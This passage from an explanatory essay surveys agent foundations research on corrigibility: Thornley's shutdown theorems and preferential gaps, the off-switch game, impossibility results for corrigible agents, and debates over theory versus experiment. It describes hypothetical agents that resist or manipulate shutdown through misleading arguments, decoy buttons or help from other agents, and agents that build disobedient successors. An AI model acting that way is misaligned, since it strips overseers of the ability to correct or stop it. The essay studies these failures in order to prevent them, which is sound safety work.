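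The third theorem shows that patient agents will sacrifice some of what they value to control the shutdown button. An agent that would give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it discovering the 101. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so there is a tradeoff between usefulness and safety.

Developers could try to train agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training. It might still use misleading arguments, decoy buttons or help from other agents. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

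*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that philosophers dispute several of the theorems' assumptions, including transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and the assumption that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. These disputes are mostly about what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what useful agents will be like. But they suggest that an agent could violate one of the assumptions without being irrational.

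### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proposes to give up completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Without completeness, an agent can have a preferential gap, which means it prefers neither option and a small improvement to one need not make it prefer that one, as it would if the agent were indifferent. With such gaps, the fact-finding agent could prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length but have no preference between any short run and any long one.

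With some further conditions, this implies that the agent ignores how likely each length is. Suppose that leaving the button alone yields 5 facts in a short run and 10 in a long one, and that the two are equally likely. The agent loses one fact by interfering, whatever the length, but cuts the chance of a short run to 0.1. An ordinary agent interferes, because doing so raises its expected total from 7.5 to 8.5. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, finds that interfering is worse at both lengths, and leaves the button alone.

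A version of the coin problem may remain. Suppose that a long run yields 10 facts if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, and that a short run yields none either way. An arm that shuts the agent down on tails would raise the average for long runs from 5 to 10 and leave the average for short runs unchanged. An agent that followed the rule literally would build the arm.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which each action includes a decision about whether to shut down. The agent's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about the rest of the action must not depend on each other.

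Developers would still have to train an agent to have these gaps. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing shutdown behaviour, cites work on this by Thornley and four colleagues. Their approach uses random choice, because an agent with no preference between two run lengths has no reason to choose either one reliably. Thornley's doubts about a trained aversion apply here too, because an agent might show the right gaps only in training. But the length of a run is a much simpler concept than manipulation, so an agent may be more likely to learn it correctly.

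### Correction as agents become more capable

Researchers have proved that several simple designs fail, and they know exactly when an agent will defer in simple games. They have not yet shown that any design stays correctable as the agent becomes more capable.

In the off-switch game, learning more can make an agent less willing to defer. Agrawal and colleagues work this out for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human's choices are more random the larger β is. The robot defers if and only if

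|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

If the robot learns enough about people to halve σ, the range of μ over which it defers shrinks to a quarter of its width, unless the human's judgement also improves.

A more capable agent can also change itself and build other agents, so its corrigibility has to extend to its changed self and to the agents it builds. An agent might trust its successor's reasoning and still have no reason to make the successor obey a shutdown command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single discounted sum of rewards can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where it can switch itself off or rewrite its own rewards. The paper proposes replacing the single reward with several objectives in a strict order of priority.

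A strict rule that puts operators' control first would stop an agent from giving up that control for a slightly better result, as the agent on the building site did. But Soares and colleagues warn against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They leave open the question of how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying correctable.

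## The case for theory as a route to safety, and the case against

Agent foundations has not yet produced a design for an agent that stays correctable as it becomes more capable. The case for continuing the research rests on roughly four premises:

1. Experiments on present AI systems cannot settle how much more capable systems will behave.
2. Agency has a compact theory, in which a few principles explain a great deal.
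3. Researchers can apply the theory to the networks that developers actually train.
4. They can find it before developers build systems that are dangerous without it.

Critics have attacked all four, and some of the critics work in the field themselves.

### What experiments can settle

In June 2026, researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, founded a nonprofit called Sequent. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), they think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they doubt that experimental work at AI companies will give anyone confidence before training starts that it will be safe. Ideally, they write, developers would have a proof that their approach was safe before building the system.

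The worry is reasonable because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. For example, watching a model that cannot disable its off switch gives little evidence about how a model that can disable it would behave.

In an August 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair of the research group Dovetail wrote that he found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. That work consists of reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He said the agents he wanted to understand did not exist yet, and that creating one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He did not think existing models displayed what he was trying to explain. He also believed that he and his colleagues already knew enough facts about agents from ordinary life but lacked an understanding of them.

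He compares the field to computer science. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results without checking them against physical machines, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. He adds that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try, and that cosmologists have a precise theory of the early universe although they can't intervene in it.

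These comparisons support Altair less than he suggests. The physicists who built the first reactor had spent years measuring how neutrons behave in uranium, and cosmologists check their theories against telescope data. Altair also wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory of computation to build better computers. One commenter doubted this, and another recalled that Turing had developed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he was not very confident in his account.

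The longest reply came from a self-described outsider to AI safety whose account is now anonymous. They argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail, and only experiments can tell them apart. Researchers have two kinds of partial agent to study, people and current AI models, and the AI models are easy to question. The critic saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about the first powerful AI systems if it has no implications for either kind. They added that thinking alone cannot establish how far the systems we want to align behave like agents at all.

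The commenter aysja answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thought, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic replied that scientists then tested and corrected such ideas. Altair said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and plans to test his theory once it is definite enough to support strong claims. He had been working on it for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more.

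So they disagree mainly about when to test. Altair is right that researchers have little to test until somebody has a conjecture. But a researcher who waits for a finished theory may spend years on the wrong definitions. AI agents have also become far more capable since Altair wrote, which weakens his reason for ignoring them.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is also beyond the reach of experiments. Cole Wyeth, who has proved theorems about AIXI, offered a counterexample. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from AIXI's prior, even without training for the task, and an experiment found that they were. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and it concerns learning more than agency.

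A similar argument followed *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, which the LessWrong user IanWS published in June 2026. One commenter argued that nobody can do empirical work on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so researchers can study one only through theory. Another replied that many kinds of mind are possible, and that the systems developers are building now are evidence about which kind they will end up with. The first commenter objected that an AI system might invent a new kind of AI.

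That possibility limits what any experiment can establish, but it creates the same difficulty for theory. A theorem about future agents applies only if they satisfy its premises, and nobody can check that in advance either.

### Whether agency has a compact theory

Altair's critic argued that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a clean mathematical definition, and that people remember the elegant theories that turned out to describe the world but forget the many more that did not. The critic quoted an earlier exchange between a commenter called Villiam and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Villiam had imagined two groups studying the planets, one looking for a simple law and the other expecting endless exceptions. In his story, the first group's successors succeed. Ngo had replied that the result might be different if the groups were studying what makes people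 happy or what makes start-ups succeed, because the group looking for a simple law might spend a long time on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

Ngo then joined the discussion and said he had changed his mind. He now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Mateusz Bagiński took a middle position. He wrote that the theory of agents might resemble either the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. He considered the question open.

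Wyeth doubts that there is an elegant theory to find. In *We are confused about agency*, published in February 2026, he examines the title phrase, which people in the field often use to argue for delaying AI development until more mathematics is done. He thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that "confused" is the wrong description. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already contain a large literature on agency, with many shared concepts. He compares agency to life. Biologists know general principles, such as evolution, and some limits imposed by thermodynamics, but no short theory covers the great variety of mechanisms that organisms use. Wyeth thinks that expected utility maximisation works well for ideal agents, but that agents with limited computing power may need different models for different aspects of their behaviour.

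One reply was that the problems with expected utility maximisation are clues to a better paradigm, as problems with space and time were before Einstein. Another argument in the same exchange was that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are removed, just as newer physical theories contain older ones as special cases. Wyeth answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like but doesn't show that one exists.

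Another reply accepted the comparison with life but drew the opposite conclusion. Biologists before Darwin also had an extensive literature, yet they lacked the concepts they most needed. A theory can also help when its subject is complicated. A laptop's operating system needs a lot of detail to handle the keyboard, screen and network, but someone who knows its design understands it far better than someone who has only the machine code.

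The results proved so far fit Wyeth's picture fairly well. Causal states give a compact theory of optimal prediction, but the theory of prediction with limited memory is much less developed. Logical induction describes a reasoner that does not know all the consequences of its beliefs, but it is not a theory of action. Each of these theories covers one aspect of an agent, and no theorem yet unites them. This is only weak evidence for Wyeth's picture, because a field on the verge of a unifying theory might look the same.

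The concept of an agent may also be the wrong place to start. *Agency is not a natural kind*, another LessWrong post, argues that the word does not pick out a real category, mainly by criticising the idea that agents have coherent preferences. A commenter objected that many accounts of agency do not depend on that idea. If so, the criticism does not apply to those accounts, but the fact that there are so many also shows how far people are from agreeing on a definition.

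IanWS warns that mathematics can hide this kind of vagueness. His example is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries, which begins with cases such as an employee who keeps work separate from private life. Critch later defines a boundary using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. IanWS likes the original concept but worries that the definition makes an approximate idea look more precise than it is. He would prefer researchers to state their assumptions as explicit axioms. One commenter saw a tension in IanWS's criticism that the field has both too little rigour and too much formalism. However, work can have both faults if it gives a rigorous proof based on a poorly thought-out definition.

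Safety may not require a general theory of agency. Wyeth suggests working on the specific confusions that matter for safety, such as how to design a learning system whose knowledge people can read, and what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it. Someone objected in reply that researchers can't understand how to change an agent's goals without understanding much of the rest of the agent. That seems plausible for some questions, but researchers have got definite results on the shutdown problem without a complete theory.

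### Applying a theory to trained networks

A theory of agency could be correct and still not help with the systems developers build. One commenter on IanWS's essay described ending a talk in Tokyo by asking why researchers had not applied their mathematics to modern language models. The commenter wanted to know, for example, whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction to compute its next token, and whether Claude finds natural abstractions in its own weights or in Minecraft. They had seen only a few papers that came close to such questions, and pointed out that most of those relied on asking the models how they would decide, which requires no mathematical theory of agency.

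One obstacle is that training doesn't produce systems in the form the theories describe. Altair's critic quoted Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's original agenda, who expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of improvised parts with no separate component for the goal. Such a system may contain nothing that corresponds to the utility function in a theorem about agents.

Wyeth similarly points out that people can write a program so that they can prove it works, but they can't verify an arbitrary program. A theory might therefore help somebody design a safe agent from the start but offer little help with an existing network. Developers would then have to adopt the new design, which might be more expensive or less capable than what they have. An agent designed from theory might still be hard to interpret. Wyeth expects that even practical approximations of AIXI would become opaque as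 they learned.

Some of the field's results avoid this problem by making no assumption about how an agent works. For instance, the theorem by Richens and colleagues lets an evaluator recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. Such results apply in principle to trained networks, but because they assume so little, they also reveal little about how those networks work internally.

Impossibility results may be useful even without a full theory. Shallow Review describes the field's plan as finding out what cannot work and what any aligned system must be like, then using this knowledge to design safe systems. Knowing that utility indifference fails, for example, could keep a developer from relying on it. But someone who wants to use Thornley's theorems to predict that a particular model will resist shutdown needs experiments to establish that the model has the kind of preferences the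 theorems describe. Theory can narrow down what those experiments should test for.

### The separate case for computational mechanics

Researchers who use computational mechanics argue instead that because developers train language models to predict, a theory of prediction should imply something definite about what is inside them, which anyone can check. They do not need a theory of agency, and they do not claim that experiments on present systems are uninformative.

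In an early funding proposal, Simplex gives an example of abstraction. Suppose a transformer learns two processes. One emits A, then B, then either letter at random, and repeats. The other does the same with X and Y. The processes share a structure but no symbols, so the network could learn them as two unrelated patterns. Simplex expects each process to have its own belief geometry in its own plane of the residual stream. If the two planes are nearly perpendicular, the network should be unable to use evidence from one alphabet to predict the other. If they line up, it should be able to predict strings that follow the same pattern but mix all four letters, even though it never saw such strings in training. Researchers can measure both the angle between the planes and the network's predictions, so the hypothesis is falsifiable.

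Simplex also proposes testing other methods on networks trained on processes with known belief geometries. Researchers usually have no right answer against which to check a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model, but in these networks they can compare it with the known geometry. The theory can therefore be useful for judging other tools even if large models turn out not to follow it closely.

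The proposal lists ways the whole approach could fail. Computational mechanics most naturally describes optimal prediction, and real models are not optimal. Important features of a network may come from its architecture, which in the worst case would make a theory based on the training data useless for interpretability. The approach also has to scale to the largest models.

Later experiments have encountered all three difficulties. Piotrowski and colleagues had to add the restrictions of attention to the theory before it matched their transformers. Dai and colleagues found that language models use something cruder than optimal updating, and Levinson searched a large model for simplices but found little convincing evidence of them. Still, the theory made precise predictions, so these researchers found its limits within about two years, whereas much of agent foundations has had no comparable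 test.

Even a complete theory of prediction would leave a gap that matters for safety, because a system's predictions do not reveal its goals. If researchers found that a model accurately believed its user was about to make an expensive mistake, they still would not know whether it would warn the user or take advantage of the mistake. A pretrained model may represent the aims of the people whose writing it predicts, but these are beliefs about other people's goals. Once developers train the model further to earn rewards, its outputs are no longer simply predictions of text, and a theory of prediction does not specify what goals they serve.

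Knowing a system's beliefs could still help catch some kinds of misbehaviour. If a model's output described a program as safe while its activations represented a strong belief that the program was unsafe, an operator would have reason to distrust the model even without knowing its motive. But nobody can yet use this theory to read such beliefs reliably in large models. Riechers told Filan that he would call computational mechanics a foundation that helps people ask better questions, not the answer to all of interpretability and AI safety.

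### Time, and AI that can prove theorems

MIRI has moved from this research to policy work and public communication. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, announced on LessWrong in August 2024 that he was leaving the institute and looking for funding. MIRI may still value the theory, since anyone who believes that theory is necessary and will take decades has a strong reason to try to slow AI development. IanWS and the commenter who disagreed with him about method both put preventing superintelligence, at least for now, ahead of any technical research.

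AI might shorten those decades. In March 2026 a LessWrong user called Valentine asked *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. Valentine's impression was that most people thought the work could not go fast enough if powerful AI was close, but that it seemed worth trying with AI's help. A researcher who works with David Lorell, co-author of *Natural Latents*, replied that Lorell tried giving problems to language models about once a day. The researcher said the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding relevant known facts. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. They were almost always useless for anything novel, producing sentences that sounded relevant but did not make sense.

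The same researcher later reported that AI was greatly speeding up the pair's programming and could run simple empirical tests well. Asked about newer models, the researcher said that they were better at what earlier models could already do, and that tests of them on new theory were still under way.

AI systems produced important new proofs in the autumn of 2026, so the answer from March now looks out of date about what AI can do in mathematics. If proofs become easy to produce, some of the delays in agent foundations should get shorter. A computer check would have caught the invalid step in the proof about natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell had to withdraw, and an AI system might have found the replacement much sooner. The open question of whether joint AIXI can learn environments that involve chance also seems precise enough to give to an AI system.

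Many of the field's problems are not in this form. For example, nobody has defined the "amount of agent structure" in a program, or what would follow from an action that an agent can prove it won't take. A system that proves conjectures can't work on these problems until somebody supplies the definitions.

A proof checker also cannot verify that a definition captures what people care about. Under the definition in Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator can count as a model of a system even if its behaviour carries no information about that system. A developer who relied on the paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", would be misled even if a computer had confirmed every step of the proof.

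Fast automated proofs can indirectly help researchers choose definitions. A researcher could propose ten definitions of corrigibility and have an AI system look for absurd consequences of each, such as counting an agent as corrigible even though it builds disobedient successors. Soares and colleagues found failures of this kind by hand. With AI doing the search, researchers might reject a bad definition in an afternoon instead of a year. This would catch definitions with consequences people recognise as wrong, but not those that fail in ways nobody thinks to ask about.

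There is still little direct evidence of AI contributing to agent foundations. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a LessWrong post from October 2026 whose author worked under Ngo's supervision, is one example. It treats an agent at different times as different players in a game, and studies how they can settle into an outcome that is bad for all of them even when the agent's time preferences are consistent. The post extends the author's earlier model of self-sabotage, and the author states that the mathematics was "developed with substantial AI assistance". This shows that AI is contributing to current work in the field, but one post cannot show how much faster the field is moving or whether AI is choosing any of the field's concepts.

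Sequent, since renamed Resolution, plans to automate alignment research. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says he respects its search for principled theories of intelligence but worries that the plan will speed up AI capabilities, because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher. He wrote this after Resolution had offered him a job and withdrawn the offer, but the argument doesn't depend on that dispute. If the same system can do both kinds of research, people will get the theory sooner but will also need it sooner. Capabilities research may gain more, because developers can measure whether a new model performs better, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a definition of corrigibility is right.
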